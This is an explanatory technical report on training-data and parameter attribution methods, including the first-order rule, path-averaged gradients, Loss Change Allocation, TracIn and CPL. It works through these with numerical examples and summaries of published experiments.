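# Explaining changes in model behaviour by projecting training updates onto query gradients

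## How an inner product links a parameter update to a change in behaviour

Projecting training updates onto query gradients is a way to work out why a neural network's behaviour changed during training. A neural network computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes these parameters in many small steps. A researcher can pick a behaviour, such as the score the network gives to one particular answer, and estimate how much any one step changed it. The estimate is the inner product of the step's update and the behaviour's gradient, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Because the estimate is a sum, it can be split to show how much of the change came through a given parameter or from a given training example.

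Most research on why models behave as they do starts from the finished network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think that this leaves out the more scientific question of why the network developed the behaviour at all. They also argue that a developer who notices a model starting to memorise sensitive text can change the data before the memorisation sets in, whereas repairs after training tend to be brittle. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, treat the study of training as its own research programme, aimed at prediction and intervention. Inner-product methods give something more modest, an itemised account of one actual training run, which may not predict what a different run would have done.

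### The first-order rule

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a classifier or a language model, it is usually close to zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right answer, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. A slope of 3 means that raising that parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003.

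Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves every parameter slightly against its slope, and the learning rate, η, sets how far. Calculating the gradient over all the training data before every move would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples. Each move is called a training step. Engineers periodically save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint.

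Write θ for the parameters before a step and θ + Δθ for the parameters after it, so that Δθ is the parameter update. The same notation serves for the difference between two checkpoints many steps apart. Now choose a query f, the behaviour whose change needs explaining. It could be the loss on one example, the loss averaged over a dataset, or a logit, which is the raw score a model gives an answer before it converts scores into probabilities. The gradient of f with respect to the parameters is the query gradient, q. If there were only one parameter, the change in f would be roughly slope times distance. With many, each parameter adds its own slope times its own distance:

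f(θ + Δθ) − f(θ) ≈ ⟨q, Δθ⟩ = q₁Δθ₁ + q₂Δθ₂ + …

This is the first-order rule, a Taylor expansion cut off after its first-order term. A parameter contributes to the predicted change only if its gradient is nonzero and it moves, as Lan, Liu and colleagues point out for changes in loss in *LCA* (2019).

The left-hand side is "after minus before", so a negative value means that the loss fell. The rest of this report keeps that sign convention, which Lan and colleagues also use. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the opposite one, giving a training example a positive score if it reduced the loss on a test example, so its scores need their signs flipped before any comparison. When the query is an answer's logit, a negative value means only that the logit fell, which is an improvement only if the answer is wrong.

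### Large steps and the path-averaged gradient

The rule applies the slope at the starting point to the whole step. Take a single parameter θ and the loss ½(θ − 1)², which has slope θ − 1 and its minimum at θ = 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where the loss is 0.5 and the slope is −1. With a learning rate of 1, the update is +1, and the first-order estimate of the change in loss is (−1) × (+1) = −1. The true change is only −0.5, because the step lands on the minimum, where the loss is 0.

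For a learning rate η, the estimate in this example is −η and the true change is −η + η²/2. At η = 0.1 these are −0.1 and −0.095, which are close enough for most purposes. At η = 2 the estimate is −2, but the loss does not change because the step lands at a point of equal height on the other side of the minimum. At η = 3 the estimate is −3 but the loss rises by 1.5, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The gap generally grows with the square of the step, so Pruthi and colleagues write the neglected remainder as a term of order ‖Δθ‖².

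In real networks, these errors can add up to a large total. Lan and colleagues summed first-order estimates over whole training runs of small image classifiers and compared the totals with the actual fall in loss. The totals overstated the fall by 75% in the best configuration and by about 4,250% in the worst. The errors did not cancel across steps, which fits earlier observations that loss surfaces mostly curve upwards, as the parabola does.

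Pruthi and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.978 between first-order estimates and true changes, step by step, for 100 test images on a small digit classifier. They had chosen lower learning rates and larger batches for these experiments. The two findings are compatible because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If every estimate is double the true change, the estimates correlate perfectly with the true changes but add up to twice the real total. The rule can therefore be good for ranking but poor for estimating the total change, and the size of the steps matters for both.

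The repair is to replace the slope at the start of the step with the average slope over the step. Go from θ to θ + Δθ in a straight line, with t running from 0 to 1. At each point on the line, f changes at a rate equal to the inner product of the local query gradient with Δθ. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of those rates is the whole change, and since Δθ is the same at every point it comes outside the integral:

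f(θ + Δθ) − f(θ) = ⟨q̄, Δθ⟩, where q̄ = ∫₀¹ ∇f(θ + tΔθ) dt

The vector q̄ is the path-averaged gradient. The equality is exact for a differentiable query, however large the update. In the example, the slope rises evenly from −1 to 0, so its average is −0.5. Multiplying this average by the update of +1 gives −0.5, which is the true change.

For a network, the integral has no convenient formula, so researchers sample gradients at a few points along the line. Lan and colleagues use Simpson's rule, which weights the gradients at the start, middle and end in the proportions 1, 4 and 1. On the parabola this gives (−1 − 2 + 0)/6 = −0.5, which is again exact. They add more points wherever the error in a single step exceeds 0.001. With this refinement, their totals came within 0.3% of the actual change in loss in every configuration, but it required at least twice the computation.

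Only the query gradient is averaged. The optimizer, which turns gradients into updates, computed the training gradients once, at the start of the step, and those fixed gradients determined the update. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) emphasise this asymmetry in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. In the parabola example, the update stays +1 throughout, and only the slope that multiplies it varies.

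An attribution is complete if its parts add up to the whole change it is meant to explain. Any division of ⟨q̄, Δθ⟩ is complete, but a division of ⟨q, Δθ⟩ is complete only as far as the first-order rule is accurate. Completeness is a useful check, but two complete attributions can disagree. Suppose f = θ₁θ₂ and both parameters go from 0 to 1, so that f rises by 1. Along the straight line, each parameter gets 0.5. Along a path that moves θ₁ first and then θ₂, θ₁ gets nothing and θ₂ gets the entire rise. The straight line is the natural path to use for one training step. Between two checkpoints thousands of steps apart, it replaces a winding path that nobody recorded, so the total is more trustworthy than the parts.

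### Two choices: the query and the split

Every method built on this inner product has to settle which behaviour to measure, the query, and how to divide the result, the split.

A poorly chosen query can make the result uninformative. If the query is the loss on the same batch that plain SGD has just used, then Δθ = −ηq, and parameter i's first-order contribution is −ηqᵢ², which is never positive. Every parameter then appears to help reduce the loss at every step, whatever the update actually did. Lan and colleagues instead measure the loss on the entire training set, and they find both positive and negative contributions.

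To illustrate the split with small numbers, let q = (−2, 1) and Δθ = (0.3, 0.1). Their inner product is −0.5.

Split by parameter, this change is −0.6 from the first parameter and +0.1 from the second, so the second pushed the loss up slightly. The change can also be split by direction, using a basis of perpendicular vectors u of length one in parameter space. Each direction contributes ⟨u, q⟩⟨u, Δθ⟩. For the two diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the contributions are −0.2 and −0.3, so neither raises the loss, although the update and the query are the same as before. A set of directions too small to span the whole space would leave a remainder.

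Suppose the update came from two training examples, which contributed (0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.2). Splitting the inner product by training example gives −0.5 and 0, and it can also be split by training step, with one total for each step. These splits can be combined, for instance into a part for each parameter at each step.

The main methods are combinations of this kind. Loss Change Allocation, from Lan and colleagues, is used to find the parameters that lowered the loss, and TracIn, from Pruthi and colleagues, is used to find the training examples that moved the loss on a test example. The exact path kernel of Bell and colleagues rebuilds a model's prediction from its training steps. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends that reconstruction to commonly used optimizers and also splits it by parameter. POLCA, from *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti,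 Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025), splits the loss along directions in which the loss surface curves strongly. The method in *Gradient Atoms* (2026) searches the training gradients for update directions that clusters of documents share, and needs no behaviour chosen in advance.

| Method | Query | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Loss Change Allocation | Loss on the whole training set | Parameter and training step |
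| TracIn | Loss on one test example | Training example, summed over steps or checkpoints |
| Exact path kernel | Model output on one input | Training example and training step |
| ExPLAIND | Model output on one input | Training example, parameter and training step |
| POLCA | Loss on one example | Basis direction and interval between checkpoints |
| Gradient Atoms | None chosen in advance | Directions found in the training gradients |

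### From an update back to training examples

A split by parameter or direction needs only q and Δθ. A split by training example also needs a record of how the optimizer built the update. For plain SGD this is simple. If the batch holds n examples and gₖ is the loss gradient on example k, then

Δθ = −(η/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

and example k's part of the inner product is −(η/n)⟨q, gₖ⟩. If the query is a loss and its gradient points broadly the same way as gₖ, the part is negative: training on example k lowered the queried loss as well. Pruthi and colleagues observe that there is no obvious way to share out the true change in loss among the members of a batch. The inner product allows it because it is linear in the update.

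Few large models train with plain SGD, however, and each refinement of it complicates the sum.

With momentum, the optimizer moves along a running total of gradients, in which each gradient's weight shrinks by a constant factor per step. If the factor is 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago has about 35% of the weight of the newest one. Lan and colleagues put the average age of the information in such an update at nine steps. An update therefore includes contributions from examples outside the current batch, and dividing it among training examples requires the gradients from earlier batches, as they were computed at the time.

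The Adam optimizer (Kingma and Ba, 2014) adds a separate scale for each parameter. It keeps a fading average m of past gradients and another, v, of their squares. *Gradient Descent, Stochastic Optimization, and Other Tales* (2022) explains that both averages start at zero and are too small in the first steps, so Adam uses corrected versions, m̂ and v̂. It then moves each parameter by −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter with a steady gradient of 100 and one with a steady gradient of 0.01 therefore move about equally far. This per-parameter scaling is a form of preconditioner. In the split by example, it divides each entry of gₖ by √v̂ + ε before the inner product, so parameters whose gradients are usually small count for much more than they would under SGD.

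Weight decay shrinks every parameter towards zero at each step. An older way to do this adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, but then Adam's scaling distorts the penalty along with everything else. Loshchilov and Hutter's *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) takes the shrinkage out of the scaling and applies it directly, as a separate term −ηλθ, where λ sets the strength. The result is AdamW:

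Δθ = −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With a constant learning rate of 0.001, each step then removes 0.01% of a parameter, so a parameter that received no gradient would shrink to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps. Because no training example produced this shrinkage, a complete account must include its effect as a separate term, −ηλ⟨q, θ⟩ or its path-averaged counterpart. Eichin and colleagues do so in their exact decomposition for AdamW.

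Adam's scaling raises a further difficulty, because v̂ itself depends on the training examples. Suppose the first batch of a run has two examples, whose gradients on some parameter are 1 and 3. The average gradient is 2, √v̂ is also 2, and (ignoring ε and weight decay) the parameter moves by −η. The split assigns a quarter of that movement to the first example and three quarters to the second. But without the second example, the scaling would have adjusted and the parameter would still have moved by −η, so the example assigned three quarters of the movement made no difference to it.

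In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much ignoring the optimizer worsens predictions of the effect of removing a training example. They dropped single examples from single training steps, finished training, and compared the real effects on the loss with the predicted ones. For a GPT-2 model trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001, predictions from a formula that assumed SGD had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the real effects. The correlation was 0.73 for a formula that tracked the effect of the removal through AdamW's momentum and scaling.

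## Loss Change Allocation: which parameters lowered the loss

Momentum and Adam do not complicate a split by parameter, which needs only the update itself. Loss Change Allocation (LCA), which Lan and colleagues developed at Uber AI, applies this split at every step of a training run. Its query is the loss L on the whole training set, and the allocation to parameter i at one step is

Aᵢ = q̄ᵢ Δθᵢ

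Here Δθ is the update at that step and q̄ is the path-averaged gradient of L, which Lan and colleagues estimate with Simpson's rule.

A run of T steps on a network of K parameters produces a table of T × K allocations, all in the units of the loss. Each row sums to the change in loss at one step. Each column sums to one parameter's net contribution over the whole run, and adding the column sums for a layer's parameters gives the layer's contribution. Lan and colleagues call a parameter with a negative allocation "helping" and one with a positive allocation "hurting".

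An update to a parameter can raise the loss for several reasons. The parameter's gradient on the batch may have the opposite sign to its gradient on the full training set. Momentum may keep the parameter moving in the same direction after its gradient has changed sign, or the step may overshoot.

The method is slow because it needs the gradient of L, which ordinary training never computes. Each step requires at least two new passes over the entire training set, one for the gradient at the midpoint and one for the gradient at the end, while the gradient at the start is reused from the previous step. For a network of 273,066 parameters, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one GPU, so a run of 5,000 steps needs 25 to 28 hours of GPU time. The allocations for that run take up about 6 gigabytes.

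### How many parameters help

Lan and colleagues studied four small image classifiers, the largest with about 1.4 million parameters. Two of them, a three-layer fully connected network and the convolutional network LeNet, learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other two, AllCNN and the 20-layer ResNet-20, learned to sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The training runs did not use common refinements such as data augmentation and learning-rate decay.

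Barely more than half of the parameters helped at an average step:

| Network and dataset | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 57.8% | 55.8% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 51.1% | 50.2% |

These shares exclude parameters with an allocation of exactly zero. In the fully connected network, around 20% of parameters had zero allocation, mostly because they connect to edge pixels that are never lit.

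The set of parameters that helped changed from step to step. *Introducing LCA* (Zhou, Liu and Lan, 2019), a blog post by three of the method's developers, reports that even the most reliable parameters in the ResNet helped only 53% of the time, and the least reliable still helped 48% of the time. A typical parameter in that network reversed direction about every seven steps, and its gradient changed sign about every ten. The developers describe a parameter as swinging across the bottom of a valley. It helps on the way down, then momentum carries it up the far side, where it hurts, before it turns back.

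The share of parameters that help is a poor measure of how efficiently a network is learning, because it ignores how much each parameter changes the loss. Training can therefore work well even when the share is near 50%. If one parameter lowers the loss by 0.01 and nine others each raise it by 0.001, the loss falls although only 10% of the parameters helped. Sizes vary widely in practice. Lan and colleagues found that the largest allocations, helpful and harmful, contribute about three times as much as they would under a normal distribution.

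### Layers that raise the loss

Summing allocations over a whole layer and a whole run should remove most of this noise. By this measure, every layer in the two MNIST networks lowered the loss overall. In the ResNet trained with SGD, the first and last layers raised it. This result held over ten runs, with p-values below 0.0001 for both layers.

Lan and colleagues tested whether a network does better when a layer whose movement raises the loss is frozen at its random starting values. Freezing the last layer of a ResNet lowered the final loss on both training and test data, even though the other layers then reduced the loss less than before. Freezing the first layer did not improve the final loss, because the other layers' smaller reductions cancelled the gain from freezing. In AllCNN, the last layer also raised the loss, but freezing it made the final loss worse.

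A positive total is therefore a reason to try freezing a layer, but it predicts the result poorly. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lan and colleagues thought this limited the method's usefulness, since someone who finds a harmful layer does not know whether to improve it. Two reviewers pointed out that earlier work had already reported benefits from freezing the last layer.

Harmful layers also appeared in two other VGG-type networks and in a ResNet for MNIST, but AllCNN trained with Adam had none.

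Lan and colleagues propose lag as the explanation. All parameters oscillate, and the loss curve along each one changes shape as the others move. Suppose a parameter climbs a slope of 3 by 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.3. Before it moves back, changes in the other parameters flatten the slope to 1 and lower the loss by 0.2. The return journey then lowers the loss by only 0.1. The loss is back where it started, but LCA assigns +0.2 to the first parameter and −0.2 to the others. A layer that always lags slightly behind its neighbours could accumulate such positive values throughout training.

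To test this, they trained the ResNet with the last layer's information delayed by nine steps down to zero, and left the other layers at nine, the average delay that corresponds to momentum of 0.9. The last layer went from raising the loss overall to lowering it, almost in proportion to the reduction in delay. Meanwhile the other layers lowered the loss less, and eventually the neighbouring ones began to raise it. This is good evidence that relative delay affects how the loss change is divided among layers, but weaker evidence that the last layer was lagging in the original runs, where every layer had the same momentum and nobody identified a source for the extra delay.

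### Batch noise and synchronised learning

Layers also tended to learn at the same training steps. For each layer and image class, Lan and colleagues picked the 20 strongest peaks in learning. A peak is a step that lowered the loss more than the steps just before and after it. In the fully connected network, all three layers peaked together on an average of 9.4 steps. When they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps, the average was 0.4.

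Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, admired the experiments but interpreted them differently. He started from a version of LCA in which every allocation is negative or zero. This version uses plain SGD, takes the loss on the current batch as the query, and makes a first-order estimate. Lan and colleagues instead used the loss on the full training set, a more accurate integration method and, in most runs, a different optimizer. Any positive allocation must come from some combination of these three differences.

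Shah guessed that the full training set mattered most. There are many ways to reduce the loss on a tiny batch, and few of them carry over to the rest of the data. The others are equally likely to help or hurt overall. Taken literally, this would mean that about 1.3% of the ResNet's parameter movements carried over, since 1.3% plus half of the remaining 98.7% gives the observed 50.7% that helped. He also explained synchrony by differences between batches. Some are easier to learn from, or contain more examples of one class, and every layer benefits at once.

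The published results partly support him. When Lan and colleagues enlarged the ResNet's batches to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training data, the share of parameters that lowered the loss rose, as he would predict, to 56.2%. But over 40% of parameters still raised the loss, even though the batches were far less noisy.

Overshooting probably accounts for some of the remainder. In runs of the fully connected network without momentum and with a learning rate ten times higher, only 53.7% of parameters helped, and they reversed direction every 3.5 steps. This configuration also had the largest first-order errors, as one would expect when steps are long relative to the curvature.

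Zhou and colleagues had already argued that batch noise could not explain the harmful layers. A batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, so on average it should move each layer in a direction that lowers the loss. This argument holds for very small steps, but on a curved surface noise raises the loss on average. For example, from the bottom of the parabola ½θ², a random step of 0.1 in either direction raises the loss by 0.005. Noise and curvature together could therefore contribute to a layer's positive total.

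They also doubted that unusual batches explain synchrony, because the steps where the parameters moved most were generally not the steps with the most learning. This does not rule out Shah's version, in which a batch rich in one class moves the parameters in a more useful direction without moving them further. But they found that the slopes of the loss for a given class also peaked together across layers. Those slopes are computed from all the training images of the class, so the mix of images in the current batch cannot directly produce them.

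Shah suggested introducing the three differences one at a time to see which produces each effect, and thought this would be a good project for a newcomer to the field. Without such an experiment, the causes of the near-even split remain uncertain.

### Machine translation

Computing full-dataset gradients is infeasible for large models. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) instead used the gradient on a new batch at each step and averaged the allocations over 15 steps. Using a new batch avoids the bias towards finding that everything helps. The method only doubled the training time for a transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

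To check the shortcut, Zhu and colleagues trained on 10,000 sentences, few enough that they could compute the full gradient, and ranked the parts of the network by contribution using each method. The two rankings agreed closely (Kendall rank correlation 0.905). The check covers only the order of about a dozen parts, so it does not establish that the allocations add up to the real change in loss. Zhu and colleagues also used the first-order rule, which had badly overstated the totals in the image networks.

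In the decoder, which writes the translation, higher layers contributed more to lowering the loss. In the encoder, which reads the source sentence, the first and last layers contributed most, though the paper's introduction singles out only the last layer and its conclusion singles out only the first. Neither half had harmful layers like the first and last layers of the ResNet.

Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, contributed little, and most of their contribution came from frequent words. Zhu and colleagues suggest that embeddings matter less because training updates them less often, and that this helps explain why rare words are hard to translate. But the matrix that turns the decoder's output into word scores also contributed little, even though every step updates it. Their formula also divides each group's allocation by its number of parameters, so an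 embedding table with millions of entries could have a low average and still account for a sizeable part of the total fall in loss.

### Choosing which parameters may move

A 2019 NeurIPS reviewer called the labels "help" and "hurt" myopic, because a movement that raises the loss now may allow a larger fall later. The reviewer proposed a test: take a step, note which parameters helped, then undo the step and repeat it, moving only those parameters. If the labels mean what they seem to mean, training should go at least as well. After the rebuttal, the reviewer complained that the authors had not discussed the experiment.

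*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with a different query, though it doesn't cite LCA. It addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which teaching a language model new material often makes it fail questions it used to answer correctly. The model first answers every question in a benchmark. The questions it gets wrong become the training set, and the rest become the mastered set. The update comes from the training set, and the query is the loss on the mastered set.

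Under plain gradient descent, the first-order contribution of parameter i is

−η × (gradient on the mastered set)ᵢ × (gradient on the training set)ᵢ

If the two gradients have opposite signs, the contribution is positive and moving the parameter promotes forgetting. Yang and colleagues call such parameters conflicting and the rest collaborative. Their method, CPL, freezes the conflicting parameters and updates the others as usual. For momentum, Adam and AdamW, it replaces the training gradient with the optimizer's upcoming update direction. With q = (−2, 1) and Δθ = (0.3, 0.1), the contributions are −0.6 and +0.1, so CPL would freeze the second parameter and the predicted change would go from −0.5 to −0.6. The remaining contributions are all negative or zero, so the loss on the mastered set cannot rise if the steps are small enough.

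They tested five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Between 47% and 76% of parameters were conflicting. As with LCA, this share doesn't determine the net effect, because the products differ in size. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, 53% of parameters were collaborative, but the conflicting ones had larger products, so the predicted net effect was forgetting.

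Before freezing anything, Yang and colleagues checked whether the undivided inner product predicts which questions a model will forget. They took the mastered questions whose loss the training gradient should raise, and compared the third with the largest predicted rise to the third with the smallest. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. Most other combinations of model and test gave similar results, but for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions, the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

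When CPL used the whole mastered set to decide what to freeze, it caused no forgetting in any combination of model and benchmark. On the medical questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 191 new answers and forgot 264 old ones with ordinary fine-tuning, while with CPL it learned 193 and forgot none. When Yang and colleagues combined all four benchmarks, fine-tuning led to forgetting on 91.7% of the mastered questions, and CPL again led to none.

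These zeros come from questions that the method used throughout training. A harder test gave CPL only about half of the mastered questions and measured forgetting on the other half. CPL then forgot 10.9% on MMLU, compared with 26.0% for fine-tuning and 14.4% for replay, which mixes old questions into the new training data. Across the four benchmarks, CPL forgot 58% to 82% fewer questions than fine-tuning. Rewording the questions also exposed some forgetting. On MMLU, CPL lost 98 answers under prompts it had not trained on, while fine-tuning lost 263.

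Two older methods, OGD and A-GEM, project the update as a whole to remove the conflict, and neither forgot more than six questions on any benchmark, so the protection does not depend on working parameter by parameter. But within the same 25 passes through the data, CPL learned about 25% to 75% more questions than the better of the two, according to the counts in the paper's comparison table (its abstract gives 20.2% to 48.2%). CPL also needed less memory than either, although it takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning because it requires the gradient on the mastered set.

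CPL therefore makes practical use of the signs of per-parameter products, but it does not settle the reviewer's question of whether removing the "hurting" movements would improve learning itself. CPL protects the loss on old questions while the model learns new ones. Which movements count as hurting is also somewhat arbitrary, since the products depend on the coordinates used to describe the parameters.

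## TracIn: which training examples moved the loss on a test example

Pruthi and colleagues at Google developed TracIn, which splits the change in loss on one test example among the training examples. The test example can be any example whose prediction someone wants to explain. Splitting by training example uses only inner products of whole gradients, so it avoids the arbitrariness of splitting by parameter.

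The method starts from an idealised score. Suppose that each training step uses a single example. Any change in the test loss at that step is then due to that example. The score of a training example z for a test example z′ adds up these changes:

TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(θₜ, z′) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, z′)], over all steps t that used z

A fall in loss counts as positive. Suppose the test loss starts at 2.0. A step on example A lowers it to 1.7, a step on B raises it to 1.8, and another step on A lowers it to 1.2. A scores 0.9 and B scores −0.1, so Pruthi and colleagues call A a proponent and B an opponent. The two scores add up to 0.8, the whole fall in loss. The idealised score is always complete in this sense, because each step uses exactly one example.

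It is also impractical, because someone would have to choose the test example before training and measure its loss at every step, and because real training uses batches.

### From the idealised score to TracInCP

The practical version, TracInCP, needs only saved checkpoints. Getting there takes several approximations, and each one loses something.

1. First-order estimates, η⟨∇ℓ(θₜ, z′), ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)⟩ for a step of plain SGD on z, replace the measured falls in loss, so the scores are no longer exactly complete.

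2. In a batch of b examples, each gets 1/b of its own inner product. This leaves out any effect of curvature that depends on two examples together.

3. Gradients at checkpoints replace gradients at every step. TracInCP assumes that training visits each example exactly once between neighbouring checkpoints, at a constant learning rate ηᵢ, and it uses the first checkpoint after the visit:

   TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(θᵢ, z), ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z′)⟩

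This loses the timing of each visit, and Barez and colleagues warn that using a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The formula also leaves out 1/b. This does not affect rankings, but it makes totals too large when training uses batches.

4. The formula assumes SGD. Pruthi and colleagues expected it to keep the same form for other optimizers, and they applied it to a house-price model that they had trained with Adam. It then ignores momentum and Adam's scaling.

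5. For larger networks, they used the gradients of the last layer only, which misses any influence that passes through earlier layers.

6. Random projection shortens the gradients. It multiplies each one by the same random matrix, which turns millions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. The inner product of two shortened gradients is correct on average, but any single estimate contains noise, and shorter vectors contain more of it. For a network trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues shortened the last layer's gradients to 1,472 numbers.

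They checked the third approximation on a small digit classifier by comparing TracInCP scores with step-by-step scores for 100 test images. Adding checkpoints improved the correlation between the two sets of scores, especially checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly. A single checkpoint from the middle of training did better than the final one. By the end of training the loss has flattened and its gradients are tiny, so the final checkpoint contains little information about how the model learned.

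### Why identical examples can get different scores

Suppose a training set contains two copies of the same example, with loss ½(θ − 1)², and the test example has the same loss. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The step on the first copy moves θ to 0.5 and lowers the test loss from 0.5 to 0.125. The step on the second copy moves θ to 0.75 and lowers the loss to about 0.031. The idealised scores are 0.375 and 0.094, so the first copy scores four times as high as the second only because it came first.

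TracInCP evaluates both copies at the same checkpoints, where their gradients are identical, so their scores must be equal. In this example, the gradient at a checkpoint saved after both steps is −0.25, and each copy scores 0.5 × 0.25², or about 0.031. The two scores add up to about 0.06, while the loss fell by 0.47. The gap is large because the gradient changes a lot between the visits and the checkpoint.

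The unequal scores are correct as a history of this particular run, since the first copy did lower the loss more. But another run would shuffle the data differently, so Pruthi and colleagues regard ignoring the order as an improvement in one sense. TracInCP is closer to an estimate of what would happen if training visited an example at each checkpoint. It can also score examples that were never in the training set, although those scores don't help explain how training produced the model.

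They also use duplicates to argue against influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing one example. Removing one of two copies may barely change the model, even if the two together had a large effect on it.

### Finding mislabelled training data

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on finding wrong labels. They trained a classifier on correct data, then changed the labels of 10% of the training examples, giving each the wrong class that the classifier rated highest. After training on the altered data, they ranked the examples by self-influence, which is an example's TracIn score for its own loss. A mislabelled example should have high self-influence because training on the other examples keeps moving the model towards the right label, so the mislabelled example's gradient stays large.

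On CIFAR-10, the altered labels lowered the test accuracy of a 56-layer ResNet from 93.4% to 87.0%. The top 20% of the TracInCP ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% for a random ranking. For influence functions and for representer points, which express a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples, the top 20% contained less than 50%. All three methods used only the last layer. Correcting the labels that TracInCP found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by either of the other methods.

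The checkpoints came from every 30th pass through the data. The checkpoint from pass 30 ranked more of the mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and the one from pass 150 ranked more of the mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Weighting all checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, gave similar results.

TracIn also outperformed both other methods on MNIST, where the network was small enough to use the gradients of all 240,000 parameters. The step-by-step version found wrong labels slightly faster than TracInCP.

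These results date from 2020 and come from small image classifiers with artificial errors, with only two rival methods for comparison. Pruthi and colleagues mention methods that find wrong labels without measuring influence, but they did not compare TracIn with any of them. The test also leaves out most of what TracIn is for, because it measures only self-influence. The inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The experiments therefore show that long gradients are a good sign of a wrong label, but not that the inner product of two different examples' gradients correctly identifies which training examples moved a given test loss.

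### The pull of large gradients

Long gradients made patterns harder to see when Pruthi and colleagues looked at pairs of different examples. They trained a text classifier on 560,000 descriptions from DBPedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and asked which training examples had worked against the correct classification of Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, as an office holder. They saw a clear pattern only after removing the training examples that the model misclassified, because these were strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples. The top three remaining opponents, all labelled "artist", were a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician.

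The formula for a single layer shows where the problem comes from. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, then the inner product for two examples is

⟨δ, δ′⟩ × ⟨x, x′⟩

The second factor compares the layer's inputs. In the last layer of an ordinary classifier, δ is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so the first factor compares the errors. With two classes, an example whose label gets a probability of 0.99 has a δ of (−0.01, 0.01). An example whose label gets 0.01 has a δ of (−0.99, 0.99), which is 99 times as long. If both have the same input x, the second therefore has 99 times the influence on every test example.

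Cosine similarity removes the effect of gradient length by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. One training gradient has length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 with it, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Another has length 2 and a cosine of 0.9. The inner products are 5 and 1.8, so the first example ranks higher by inner product. Ranking by cosine reverses the order, which is more useful for someone who wants training examples that specifically resemble the test case.

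But the first example did change the test loss more, at least to first order. Cosine similarity ignores that examples moved the parameters by different distances in training. The normalised scores are not in units of loss and do not add up to the change being explained. Normalising also makes it impossible to find wrong labels through self-influence, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.

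### Selecting layers or projecting the gradient

The full gradient of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model takes up about 4.7 gigabytes, so researchers usually keep the gradients of only some layers or apply a random projection. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares the two approaches on an OLMo model of this size. It uses cosine similarity and only the final checkpoint, so its method is related to TracInCP but does not follow training over time.

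The test used 988 pairs of prompts and answers from OLMo's fine-tuning data. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each pair, and the task was to pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording by choosing the one whose gradient was most similar to the paraphrase's. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In a harder version, OLMo wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt.

Using the full gradient, Hinterleitner and colleagues matched 99.3% of the paraphrases to the right original, but only 21.8% of the model's own answers. They then chose a subset of the model's 113 weight matrices, at each step adding the matrix that most improved accuracy. A subset with less than 5% of the parameters reached 99.8% on the paraphrases, and a small subset reached about 36% on the model's own answers.

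Randomly projecting the gradients down to 1% of their original size reproduced the full gradient's similarity scores for the paraphrases almost perfectly. It therefore reproduced the full gradient's failures too, and could not match the selected matrices. It was also slower, taking over 900 GPU hours in total, compared with about four for the selection. With enough room to store the gradients, the projections would still have taken at least 300 GPU hours.

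The 36% is probably too high, because Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the matrices by their accuracy on the same task they used to report the result. Without selection, the best type of matrix averaged 25.6% across the layers. It is also unclear what the right answer is in the harder version. When the model writes a new answer, the original training pair may not be what influenced it most, so failing to retrieve that pair may not be an error.

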